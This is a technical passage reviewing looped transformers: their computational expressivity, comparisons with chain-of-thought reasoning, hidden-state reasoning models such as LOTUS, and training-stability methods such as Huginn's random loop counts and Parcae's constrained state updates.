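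Both of Merrill and Sabharwal's papers assume averaging hard attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest relevance score and weights them equally. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every position at least a little weight. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with enough padding, this difference doesn't change what the transformer can compute. Neither does the width of the vectors, once each one has enough bits to identify its position. But if the number of bits per entry stays constant as inputs grow, attention can't count how many positions meet a condition, so the transformer can no longer simulate threshold gates. This reduces the class from TC^d to AC^d, which allows only AND, OR and NOT gates. Increasing precision beyond log n bits doesn't expand what the transformer can compute.

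The assumptions differ as follows, with loop counts and precision given up to a constant factor:

| Result | Loops | Attention | Bits per entry | Vector width | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular languages (Merrill and Sabharwal) | log n | Averaging hard | log n | Fixed for each language | None |
| Graph connectivity (Merrill and Sabharwal) | log n | Averaging hard | log n | Fixed | n³ |
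| Exactly TC^d (Merrill and Sabharwal) | (log n)^d | Averaging hard | log n | Fixed | Polynomial |
| Exactly TC^d (Svete and colleagues) | (log n)^d | Averaging hard or softmax | At least log n | Anything up to polynomial | Polynomial |
| Exactly AC^d (Svete and colleagues) | (log n)^d | Averaging hard or softmax | Constant | At least log n | Polynomial |

The constant-precision result also requires position codes that supply values the model can't compute itself, such as the remainder when a position number is divided by another number.

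Svete and colleagues also considered ordinary transformers that get more layers as inputs get longer. These have the same computational power as looped transformers if a simple procedure can generate the weights for every layer. The extra power thus comes from depth, and weight sharing lets a single model of fixed size reach that depth.

### Which limits depend on unproved conjectures?

Pairing doesn't seem to help with every recursive problem. Each intermediate result feeds one later operation in a formula but can feed several in a circuit. That difference makes circuit evaluation P-complete, meaning every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to it. If NC is smaller than P, as most theorists expect, no loop count of the form (log n)^d is enough to evaluate all circuits. A looped transformer can still evaluate a circuit level by level. Svete and colleagues give a construction whose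 loop count is proportional to the circuit's depth plus log n. For deep circuits, nobody knows a general method that is much faster than evaluating one level at a time.

These theorems prove outright what looped transformers can do, but the limits on both looped transformers and fixed stacks rest on conjectures. The limits for formula evaluation and the hardest regular languages assume that TC0 differs from NC1. The limit for directed graph connectivity assumes that TC0 differs from NL, a class of problems solvable with very little memory. The limit for circuit evaluation assumes that NC differs from P.

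The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a prominent conjecture in the same field, was disproved in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes a certain kind of Boolean formula true. It held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the OpenAI algorithm that disproved it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate disproof. Many hardness results had assumed the hypothesis, but none of the limits above did. Those limits concern how far parallel work can shorten problems that are already easy for an ordinary computer, such as evaluating a formula whose values are given. A faster 3-SAT algorithm doesn't settle that, and all three conjectures remain open.

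Yang and colleagues also cite a proof by Sanford and others that a transformer needs logarithmic depth for graph connectivity if its vectors are narrow compared with the size of the graph. The proof relies on a separate conjecture, that parallel machines with limited memory can't quickly distinguish one long cycle from two shorter ones. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't affect that conjecture either.

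### A looped transformer as a computer

Giannou and colleagues arranged the input of their program-running transformer like the memory of a small computer. The first few positions are a scratchpad, which includes a program counter that holds the address of the current instruction. The next positions hold data, and the rest hold the program. A code at each position gives that position's address.

In the simplest version, every instruction has the same form and consists of three addresses, a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction c, and otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. Each loop carries out one instruction:

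1. Attention finds the instruction whose address matches the program counter and copies it to the scratchpad.
2. Attention fetches the numbers at a and b.
3. The feed-forward networks subtract one from the other.
4. Attention writes the result back to b.
5. The feed-forward networks check the sign of the result and update the program counter.

Subtraction and jumps are enough to build every other operation. To add 3 to 4, for example, a program can subtract 3 from a spare cell that contains 0, which leaves −3, and then subtract −3 from 4, which gives 7. This takes two loops. A more elaborate version replaces subtraction with a choice of functions, each with its own working memory.

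The construction needs attention sharp enough to pick out a single position and vectors wide enough to hold an address, which takes about log n entries for an input of length n. Its memory is also fixed, because each memory cell is a position in the input. Running more loops lets the program take more steps but doesn't add memory. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has an unlimited tape, so this transformer matches it only on computations that fit in the available cells. A program that needs more memory needs a longer input and, once the addresses run out, wider vectors.

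The construction is also slow, since a program of a million steps takes a million loops. It shows that looping can express any step-by-step procedure, but it doesn't use the parallel work that lets pairing finish in a few loops.

Back De Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) built looped transformers for graph algorithms. Yang and colleagues note that the number of parameters in these models doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Precision still limits the graph's size, because a vector with a fixed number of bits can represent only a limited number of distinct vertices.

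### Approximation and timestep encoding

The results so far are about symbols, with answers that are right or wrong. Xu and Sato studied continuous functions, which turn one sequence of vectors into another without sudden jumps. They proved that a single looped layer with two attention heads can approximate any such function as closely as desired, provided that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. The number of weights depends only on the size of the input vectors, and greater accuracy comes from more loops.

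The construction divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and gives nearly the same output throughout each cell. For N tokens with d numbers each, and r loops with r greater than N, the cells have width

δ = ((r − N)/2)^(−1/((N+1)d+1))

Smaller cells give a better approximation, but r − N grows very quickly as the cells shrink. For ten tokens with one number each, the exponent is −1/12, so halving the width of the cells multiplies r − N by 2¹², or 4,096. With four numbers per token, the factor is 2⁴⁵, about 35 trillion. Smaller cells also require weights with more digits. A fixed number of weights can describe any function only because each weight can hold an unlimited amount of information.

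The theorem also applies only to a fixed sequence length, leaves out normalization, and uses softmax to imitate hard attention. *Looped Transformers* points out that the weights may also differ for each loop count. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a trained model to become more accurate if it runs for more loops.

Xu and Sato's error bound depends on how sharply the target function changes with its input. For ordinary transformers, the bound only has to account for changes to the sequence as a whole. For looped ones, it has two extra terms. One measures how much a token's output changes when the token changes but its context doesn't. The other measures how much the output changes when the context changes but the token doesn't, as with the word "bank" in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Xu and Sato attribute these terms to a weakness of looping, which is that every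 step must use the same weights.

Their remedy is timestep encoding, which tells the block which loop it is in:

h(t+1) = B(h(t), t)

Xu and Sato's timestep encoding uses a code for the loop number to set scaling factors inside the block, whereas the Universal Transformer adds its code to the hidden state. The scaling lets the shared weights act somewhat differently in each loop. In their experiments, more loops improved performance, and timestep encoding improved it further. The construction for regular languages suggests one reason why it might help. In that construction, a block without the loop number uses much of its depth to work out which positions to combine, while a stack whose layers have this information built in needs half as many layers per doubling. The disadvantage of timestep encoding is that a model running for more loops than it did in training receives codes that did not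 occur in training.

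## Should a model loop over hidden states or over written steps?

Looping over hidden states takes fewer rounds than looping over text when a model can work on many parts of a problem at once. Looping over text gives the model a growing memory and lets it draw random samples as it writes. In theory, nested expressions suit hidden-state loops, but a model still has to learn what each loop should do, and training on written solutions helps.

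### The locate-and-replace pipeline

The looped locate-and-replace pipeline was designed in response to the failures on deep nesting, and it takes the recursion out of the model. Small transformers solve only the innermost operations of an expression, write out the resulting shorter expression, and repeat the process on it. Only the text carries over from one pass to the next.

The expressions are in postfix notation, which puts each operator after its inputs and needs no brackets. With `+` for OR, `*` for AND and `-` for NOT, He's example `10+0-*1*` means ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) AND 1. It has four operators and a recursion depth of three. Each pass goes as follows:

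1. A transformer called the locator reads the string from left to right. At every symbol, it estimates the probability that an operation ready for evaluation ends there. In `10+0-*1*`, the estimate should peak at `+` and at `-`.
2. The pipeline cuts the string after each peak, giving `10+`, `0-` and `*1*`.
3. A second transformer, the replacer, rewrites each piece separately. It turns `10+` into `1` and `0-` into `1`, and copies `*1*` because nothing in it is ready.
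4. The pipeline joins the pieces into `11*1*` and sends this back to the locator.

| Pass | String at the start | Pieces | String at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `10+0-*1*` | `10+`, `0-`, `*1*` | `11*1*` |
| 2 | `11*1*` | `11*`, `1*` | `11*` |
| 3 | `11*` | `11*` | `1` |

The first pass evaluates two operators at once, so three passes are enough for all four.

The locator marks the end of an operation because a GPT-2-style model can attend only to earlier tokens, and by the time it reaches the operator it has processed the inputs. The pipeline also reverses each piece before the replacer gets it, so the operation to evaluate comes before any symbols to copy. He reports that this made the replacer significantly more accurate.

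### Accuracy at depth 12

He trained the pipeline on expressions up to five levels deep and tested it on deeper ones. On Boolean expressions of depth 12, it got 66.7% right. An ordinary transformer that gave the answer directly got 51.8%, which can't be distinguished from guessing on a test of 1,000 expressions. The pipeline's accuracy also fell more slowly with depth than the ordinary transformer's on arithmetic.

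Still, 66.7% is low for a system that only has to evaluate one or two bits at a time. Suppose that any mistake in any pass turns the final answer into a coin flip, and let s be the probability that all 12 passes are correct. Then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.667

which gives s = 0.334. Each pass must then succeed with a probability of about 0.334^(1/12), or 91%. To get 95% of the answers right at depth 12, each pass would have to be 99.1% reliable.

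The coin-flip assumption is rough. A wrong bit often does no harm, since 1 OR anything is 1. If runs with a mistake still ended in the right answer 60% of the time, reliability per pass would be only 86%. If mistakes usually garbled the string, it would be above 91%. He also observes that accuracy falls less steeply than independent errors would predict, and suggests that errors in different passes are correlated.

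Small differences in reliability compound over 12 passes. He compared ways of encoding positions for finding and solving the innermost operation. On problems extended to size 20, the locator's encoding reached 96%, and one that counts positions from the right-hand end reached 99.9%. Over 12 passes, a 96% success rate per pass gives a 61% chance of making no mistakes, while a 99.9% rate gives a 99% chance. He rejected the more accurate encoding because a model would have to recompute it whenever it generated a token.

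### What the model did not have to learn

The designer of this pipeline supplied its knowledge of recursion. He decided what counts as one step, trained the locator on labels showing where the ready operations end, and had the program feed each result back in. Neither transformer has to keep track of nesting, because a ready Boolean operation takes up at most three adjacent symbols, whether the expression around it is two levels deep or twelve. Deeper expressions make longer strings, but the task is otherwise much the same.

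Each correct pass also removes one level, so after seven passes an expression of depth 12 is back within the range of the training data. The replacer has to write a 0 or a 1, and the next pass starts from that symbol, so small numerical errors can't build up across passes. Hidden states aren't rounded this way unless the model learns to do it. The ordinary transformer was given only inputs and answers, and it didn't discover a procedure of this kind from them.

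In another test, He looped the model without the locator and replacer, and accuracy fell to zero by depth eight. This may not be strong evidence against looping alone, because He barely describes the experiment and doesn't mention looping over hidden states. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so a score of zero suggests that the model was rewriting whole expressions as text and ending up with something that wasn't a valid answer. Elsewhere, He remarks that looped transformers do not solve depth generalization, but reports no test of one.

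A single model that rewrites the whole string may struggle with longer inputs. This argument relies on a conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs well if a short program in RASP, a language that imitates the operations of transformer layers, solves the task at every length. Rewriting `100+*` as `10*` means finding a pattern in the middle and copying everything else. According to the argument, no valid RASP program can do this, because it would have to look to the right. Splitting the task between the locator and the replacer avoids the problem.

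### How much do written steps add?

Unlike the pipeline, a chain of thought keeps everything it has written. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
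| Proportional to log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results come from simulating a Turing machine, with one written token for each step. The tokens serve as the machine's memory, and attention looks up the entries it needs. The construction uses idealized attention and a slightly modified normalization step, but the upper limits don't depend on these changes.

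Writing a logarithmic number of tokens adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any specific problem where it helps. Under a standard conjecture, it isn't enough to solve directed graph connectivity. Their method for that problem writes a number of tokens proportional to n². The looped construction from earlier takes far fewer rounds but needs many blank tokens.

### Simulating a chain of thought with loops

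A looped transformer can do everything a chain of thought can do in the same number of steps, as long as the chain involves no random choices. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if an ordinary transformer reads n tokens and writes T more, always choosing the most probable one, a looped transformer can produce the same output in T loops. Compared with the ordinary transformer, the looped block has a constant number of extra layers and attention heads, and its vectors are wider by an amount that grows with log(n + T). The input also needs T blank tokens at the end, one for each token of the chain.

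In each loop, the block computes the next token at the end of the text so far, as the ordinary transformer would. Feed-forward layers turn the result into the embedding of a single token, and attention moves it into the next blank. A loop counter determines which positions may change, and positions already filled return to the values they had at the start of the loop. After T loops, the blanks contain the whole chain of thought.

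This simulation saves no steps and wastes computation. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the chain of thought has 50. An ordinary transformer stores its earlier results, so it sends about 150 positions through its layers in total. The looped version sends all 150 through the block 50 times, or 7,500 in total, because it fills only one blank per loop. To gain anything from looping, a model has to make progress at many positions in the same loop. The theorem also treats n and T as fixed in advance.

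### Parallel work, memory and sampling

*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) describes a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge passes a result to a later operation. A chain of thought can evaluate the graph in a number of steps proportional to its number of nodes, while a looped transformer can do it in a number of loops proportional to its depth. The flat seven-operator expression from earlier would take about seven written results or three loops. The nested one takes five rounds with either method, unless the looped model combines operators in pairs.

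Unlike a chain of thought, a looped transformer gets no extra memory as it runs, so Xu and Sato had to assume that the parallel evaluation never needs to store more than an amount proportional to the input length. Their follow-up, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), drops this assumption by letting the looped model grow with the graph. A model that writes its steps can stay much smaller. Both papers allow a different model for each input length, so their theorems don't imply that one trained model could handle deeper problems by looping more.

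The follow-up also compares equal numbers of loops and written tokens. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, about an input of 1,024 bits. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains, so a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. Hidden states contain too much information for a circuit to check every possibility this way. In general, a transformer that writes (log n)^k tokens can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), whereas one that loops (log n)^k times can solve every problem in TC^k. If the two classes differ, some problems are solvable with that many loops but not with that many tokens.

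Running one loop takes more arithmetic than generating one token, since the loop recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the delay is similar because a model writing one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle while it waits for data from memory. That is reasonable for a single user but less convincing for a server that processes many requests together, since other requests can use the idle hardware.

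Written steps have an advantage over loops because they allow sampling. A model can choose each token at random according to its probabilities, so a chain of thought can carry out a randomized algorithm. One such algorithm estimates how many combinations of true and false satisfy a Boolean formula made of AND clauses joined by ORs. Exact counting is intractable for large formulas, but random samples can give an estimate as close as desired. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that does this without randomness. Xu and Sato prove that if some counting problems of this type do need randomness, a chain of thought of polynomial length can approximate counts that no polynomial number of loops can. The result assumes that the loops are deterministic, so it would not apply to a looped model that received random numbers along with its input.

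Xu and Sato also trained both kinds of model on problems with a lot of parallel structure. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 group elements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
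| Edit distance between strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On arithmetic expressions, the task closest to nested Boolean formulas, four loops did better than 64 written steps. For the group elements, accuracy rose from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six. Combining 64 elements in pairs takes six rounds, so the model may have learned this method. But the models that wrote their steps had learned from sequential algorithms, and their shorter chains were cut-down versions of longer ones, which may partly explain their low scores. On edit distance, 64 written steps still did better than eight loops.

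Written steps did better in the sampling experiments. When asked for random valid colourings of a graph, the model using chain of thought sampled fairly evenly from the possible answers, while the looped model repeatedly produced a small subset of them.

### Learning loops from written solutions

A model can also learn from written steps and then reason in hidden states. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, turned an ordinary language model into a looped one called LOTUS. It inserts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six groups of 25. Each group corresponds to one step of a worked solution. The entire language model serves as the looped block:

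h(t) = B(E + h(t−1), q)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at the blank positions after t loops, E contains the embeddings of the blanks, and q is the stored result of reading the question. The standard setup uses up to six loops.

During training, LOTUS's output layer must predict the written solution from the hidden states after the last loop, one token per blank. A second objective trains the model to give the right final answer. After training, LOTUS skips the written solution and generates its answer directly from the hidden states.

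Fan and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on solutions written as short formulas and as full sentences:

| Method | Accuracy, formulas | Reasoning time, formulas | Accuracy, sentences | Reasoning time, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 71.5% | 339 ms | 68.4% | 964 ms |
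| LOTUS | 70.0% | 133 ms | 68.1% | 141 ms |

Writing full sentences nearly triples the reasoning time for chain of thought but hardly changes it for LOTUS. The strongest earlier hidden-state method in the paper's main comparison, which produces its latent thoughts one after another, scored 62.3% with the formula data. On three other sets of math problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for chain of thought.

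Without any reasoning steps, the same language model got 38.3% on GSM8K. Adding the blanks and loops but training only on final answers raised this to 63.3%. Training on the written solutions therefore accounts for less than 7 points of LOTUS's gain of almost 32. The number of loops matters more. Separately trained models got 14.6% with two loops, 52.6% with four and 70.0% with six. The two-loop model did much worse than the model that answered immediately.

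The hidden states also remain partly readable. When Fan and colleagues applied the output layer to them, the top prediction matched the reference solution at 70.9% of the token positions. Numbers that appeared only in a different valid solution were among the top five predictions 64.0% of the time. This readability comes from the training, since a version trained only on final answers matched 9.4% of the tokens.

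These results concern speed more than recursion depth. About 99% of GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer, and LOTUS has six groups of blanks, so for longer problems it has to write out the remaining steps. Fan and colleagues did not test whether more loops would let the model solve problems deeper than those in training.

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to programming with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A separate network compresses each written chain of thought into 64 vectors, and the looped model learns to predict these in two loops. The looped model averaged 63.6% on four coding tests, compared with 63.2% for a model that writes out its reasoning. The first token of its answer appeared about 36 times sooner, but throughput rose by only 9.2% because the model still has to write the program one token at a time.

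That is much weaker evidence for looping than the GSM8K results. A model trained to write the program with no reasoning beforehand already averaged 62.7%, so a written chain of thought added only half a point. More loops didn't help either. In a simpler version of the looped model, Grau García and colleagues measured 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight.

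## How are looped transformers trained, and how do they stop?

Developers train a looped transformer much as they train an ordinary one. They run it, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce that error. But every loop uses the same weights, so if the looped block slightly amplifies or shrinks what passes through it, the effect compounds from loop to loop. Many training methods designed for looped models aim to limit this compounding. Developers also have to choose how many loops to run in training and a rule for when the finished model stops.

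### Backpropagation through the loops

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which the training program uses to update the weights.

Backpropagation starts at the output and moves backwards through the loops. Let J(t) be the effect of a small change in h(t) on h(t+1), P(t) the direct effect of a small change in the block's weights on h(t+1), and g the effect of the final hidden state on the loss. For three loops,

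gradient = g·P(2) + g·J(2)·P(1) + g·J(2)·J(1)·P(0)

Each loop contributes one term to the gradient, and the terms from earlier loops have more factors of J. With 32 loops, the first loop's term has 31. If each factor enlarged the signal by 10%, the term would grow about 19-fold, and if each shrank it by 10%, about 4% would be left. These are the exploding and vanishing gradients that made recurrent networks hard to train in the 1990s. An ordinary transformer also multiplies such factors, but its layers have different weights, so one layer can offset another. In a looped model the factors come from the same weights, so they are more likely to all enlarge the signal or all shrink it.

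Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every loop, so training memory grows with the loop count even though the number of weights does not. One remedy, activation checkpointing, discards most of these results and recomputes them during the backward pass. This takes extra arithmetic but leaves the gradient unchanged.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, trained models that ran a six-layer block for 6, 9 or 12 loops. Over the first 2,000 training steps, the nine-loop model mostly had a higher loss than the six-loop one. The 12-loop model soon stopped improving, while its hidden state kept growing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, also found training unstable with Ouro, at a far larger scale. They began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated,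 so they switched to four loops after three trillion tokens. They suspect that compounded gradients caused the instability, but they also enlarged the training batches, so the reduction in loops may not fully explain the later stability.

The type of attention also affects training. In *LT2* (2026), looped models with sparse attention, where each token attends to only some of the others, trained without the gradient spikes seen with full attention, but ended with a slightly higher loss.

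### Keeping the hidden state under control

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, explain the growing hidden state by splitting each loop into three parts:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + D·e + R(h(t), e)

A determines how much of the old state carries over, D determines how much of the input e is added, and R contains the attention and feed-forward layers. Suppose R is absent and A is a single number. With A = 0.5, the state settles at 2·D·e. With A = 1, it gains another D·e in every loop and never settles. With A = 1.1, it grows exponentially. When A is a matrix, the size of its largest eigenvalue determines which of these happens.

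Adding e to the state fixes A at the borderline value of 1. Another common design joins e and the state end to end and multiplies them by a learned matrix, which lets A take any value. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the learned A was 1 or more in the runs that failed and below 1 in those that succeeded. Their model, Parcae, uses a diagonal A whose entries always lie between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, compared with one for the unconstrained model and two for a version with extra normalization.

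The argument leaves out R, where most of the computation happens, so it can't guarantee that the whole model is stable. But constraining A was enough to make a diverging 140-million-parameter model train, which is better evidence than the pattern of eigenvalues alone.

A block can also start close to the identity map, which returns its input unchanged, so that every J starts near 1. Each part of a layer adds its result to the existing vectors, so if the last matrix in each part starts with tiny values, the layer changes almost nothing at first. Huginn, described below, starts these matrices about 16 times smaller than its others, but its block is only roughly an identity map at the start because it also mixes in the input and rescales the result. DeepLoop, a related method covered in *Looped Transformers*, also scales up the existing vectors. For 32 layers of unrolled depth, it multiplies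 them by 8 before adding a layer's output and starts selected matrices at a sixteenth of their normal scale. The reported gain is small, with a validation loss of 2.751 instead of 2.770 in a single run.

Input re-injection keeps the problem available at every loop. Fu and colleagues also make the previous loop's output available to every layer of the next loop. They use it to determine what attention looks for, instead of adding it directly to the hidden state, and their model trained stably with 12 loops. However, *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that input re-injection made results worse in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

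Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size. Many transformers rescale only the copy that a layer reads, so the running vector can still grow. Huginn also rescales the running vector after every addition. Its developers found this necessary at scale, although most arrangements had worked in small models. Prairie and colleagues found it unnecessary once they had constrained A. Fu and colleagues saw states explode in models that already had normalization in every layer. Limiting what one loop passes to the next seems to matter more than the choice of normalization scheme.

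### Truncated backpropagation

Truncated backpropagation goes back through only the last few loops and treats the state before them as a constant, so memory stops growing with the loop count. Re-injection also lets any layers before the loop still receive a gradient, because it feeds their output e into the last few loops.

Truncating the gradient leaves out the effect of earlier loops on the result, though this may not matter much near a fixed point. If J is a single number below 1 and backpropagation covers only the last b loops, the truncated gradient misses a fraction J^b of the full one. With b = 8, it misses 0.4% when J = 0.5 and 43% when J = 0.9.

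In the second part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang and colleagues found that truncation also makes fixed points more likely to form. They trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by over 25% in models trained with full backpropagation, but by at most 2% in those trained with backpropagation through only the last two loops. A plausible reason is that full backpropagation can tune a particular five-loop path, whereas truncation trains the last loops to improve whatever state they receive. When Huang and colleagues varied the loop count during training, 400-million-parameter models trained with backpropagation through the last four or more loops had perplexity within 1% of those trained with full backpropagation.

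Fixed points can also speed up reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Huang and colleagues save the final hidden states while the model is writing. To compute the gradient, they run the block once from those states and backpropagate through that one loop several times, instead of through all six loops the model used. This halved the time for scoring and backpropagation. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 61.7%, compared with 63.2% using full backpropagation, a gap about as large as the variation between similar runs.

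### Supervision at intermediate loops

If the loss applies only to the last prediction, the earlier hidden states can take any form that helps later loops. They may be useless as answers. A developer who wants the model to stop early can add a loss after the intermediate loops as well. *Looped Transformers* reports an experiment by Bae and others on a version of the language model Gemma that runs a nine-layer block twice. The loss after the second loop always had a weight of 1:

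| Weight on the loss after loop 1 | Accuracy after loop 1 | Accuracy after loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 47.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

A weight of 0.05 improved the early answers without hurting the final ones. Larger weights improved the early answers further but made the final ones slightly worse.

Intermediate loops can also have their own targets. When worked solutions are available, a method called RELAY trains each loop to predict the corresponding step. TRM, a small puzzle-solving network, is trained with its loops divided into segments. After each segment, the training procedure computes a loss and updates the weights, and the next segment starts from the state the network has reached.

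Another method, RLTT, gives every loop credit for a correct final answer during reinforcement learning. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model trained this way scored 78.4% on the competition mathematics set MATH-500, compared with 42.4% when only the last loop got credit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the scores were 89.8% and 80.8%. Because the gap is much smaller at the higher limit, part of the benefit may be that the model learned to reach its answer in fewer tokens.

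### Fixed, matched and random loop counts

A fixed loop count is the simplest choice, and it concentrates training on the depth the model will use. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, models trained with exactly five loops had the lowest perplexity at five loops but did much worse at other counts, for which they had not been trained.

The second option is to match the loop count to the problem. A 2025 method by Fan and others, described in *Looped Transformers*, gives each training example as many loops as its solution has steps. The loss applies only to the final answer, so the model needs no labels for what each loop should do. Every training example must have a known step count, which is available for sums or lookup chains but not for ordinary text. At test time, someone must either supply the step count or have the model pick its most confident answer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped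 Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) starts from the same architecture but tries to learn when to stop.

Drawing the loop count at random requires no knowledge of the problem. Because the last loop varies, training encourages the block to keep a usable answer in the hidden state. However, part of the training goes to loop counts that the finished model may never use. The best distribution also varies. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* reports better results from drawing uniformly within a range than from using Huginn's distribution.

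### The Huginn recipe

Huginn is a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has two layers before the loop, a block of four layers and two layers after it. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. A training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a loop count r, which applies to a whole small batch of texts. All the processors use the same r, so none has to wait for another to finish extra loops.
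2. The first two layers turn the text into e.
3. Random numbers fill the initial hidden state h(0).
4. In each loop, the model joins h(t) and e, which gives 10,560 numbers per token. A learned matrix reduces these to 5,280, and the four layers of the block process the result.
5. After r loops, the last two layers predict the next token at every position. The loss applies only to these predictions.
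6. Backpropagation goes back through the last eight loops at most.

The random starting state is meant to make the model reach the same result from any starting point. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which can find the minimum of a bowl-shaped function from anywhere, provided that it uses the data at every step. They re-inject e because the model likewise needs its input at every step.

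The loop count comes from two random draws:

τ ~ Normal(mean log 32 − 1/8, standard deviation 1/2)

r = 1 + Poisson(e^τ)

Here e^τ is the exponential of τ, unrelated to the input e. The average of e^τ is 32, so the average loop count is 33. The median of e^τ is about 28, and 95% of its values lie between 11 and 75. Most batches therefore get fewer loops than average, and a few get far more. Truncation makes those few practical, because a batch with 80 loops needs no more memory for its backward pass than one with eight.

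Two earlier attempts failed. In the first, Geiping and colleagues added e to the state without a learned matrix, and the model soon had nearly the same hidden state for every token. In the second, they used the learned matrix but went back to conventional normalization. The loss fell, but the model predicted text equally well with one loop or 32 because it had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that a model uses its loops. For the successful run, they restored the stronger normalization and cut the peak learning rate to 4 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of its value in the first attempt. They changed several settings at a time, so the three runs don't show which change was decisive.

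Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the current loop number as an input, which is the idea behind Xu and Sato's timestep encoding. Models trained this way could not use more loops than they had in training.

### Learning the distribution of loop counts

Huang and colleagues keep Huginn's overall design but let training choose the distribution. Their models, with 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters, have one layer before the loop, a block of two layers and one layer after it. The learned distribution, p, assigns a probability to each loop count from 1 to 64. It starts out the same as Huginn's, scaled down to an average of five. Each batch draws a count r, and p then changes to reduce

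−A·log p(r) − λ·H(p) + μ·(average loop count − 5)²

A is positive when the batch's predictions were better than the recent average and negative when they were worse, so the first term makes successful counts more likely. H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when all counts are equally likely, so the second term prevents training from settling on a few counts. The third term keeps the average count close to five, and λ and μ set the strength of the second and third terms.

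The aim was to save memory as well as improve predictions. While a language model writes, it stores vectors called keys and values for all earlier tokens so that attention can consult them. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop. If the hidden states are close to fixed points, the set from the last loop can stand in for the others, which cuts this memory to a third in models with five loops. With this saving in place, the models with 1.6 billion parameters performed as follows:

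| Loop count in training | Perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 3.24 | 21.2% |
| Huginn's distribution | 3.10 | 47.6% |
| Learned, without entropy term | 3.12 | 36.5% |
| Learned, with entropy term | 3.07 | 47.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from varying the loop count, and learning the distribution of counts adds little. Without the entropy term, the learned distribution does worse than Huginn's. The comparison also favours varied counts, because the model trained with exactly five loops gets 50.6% on GSM8K when it keeps all its keys and values. At the smallest scale, using the final learned distribution from the start of training worked slightly better than learning it during training, so the benefit seems to come from finding a good distribution rather than from adjusting it as training proceeds.

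Huang and colleagues also changed the injection. Suppose that the input is the vector (2, 0) and the carried-over state is (−2, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), and the input has disappeared. With a carried-over state of (3, 1), the sum is (5, 1), which exaggerates the input. Their orthogonal injection first removes the part of the state that points along the input, so the result is (2, 1) in both cases. In symbols, with q for the input and s for the carried-over state, the block receives

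s − q·(q·s)/(q·q) + q

where q·s and q·q are dot products. Every loop then receives the input at the same strength. This lowered perplexity by 0.3 to 1.4% compared with Parcae's injection. The gain did not carry over to writing answers at the largest scale, where orthogonal injection got 51.7% on GSM8K and Parcae's got 52.9%.

### Adaptive computation time

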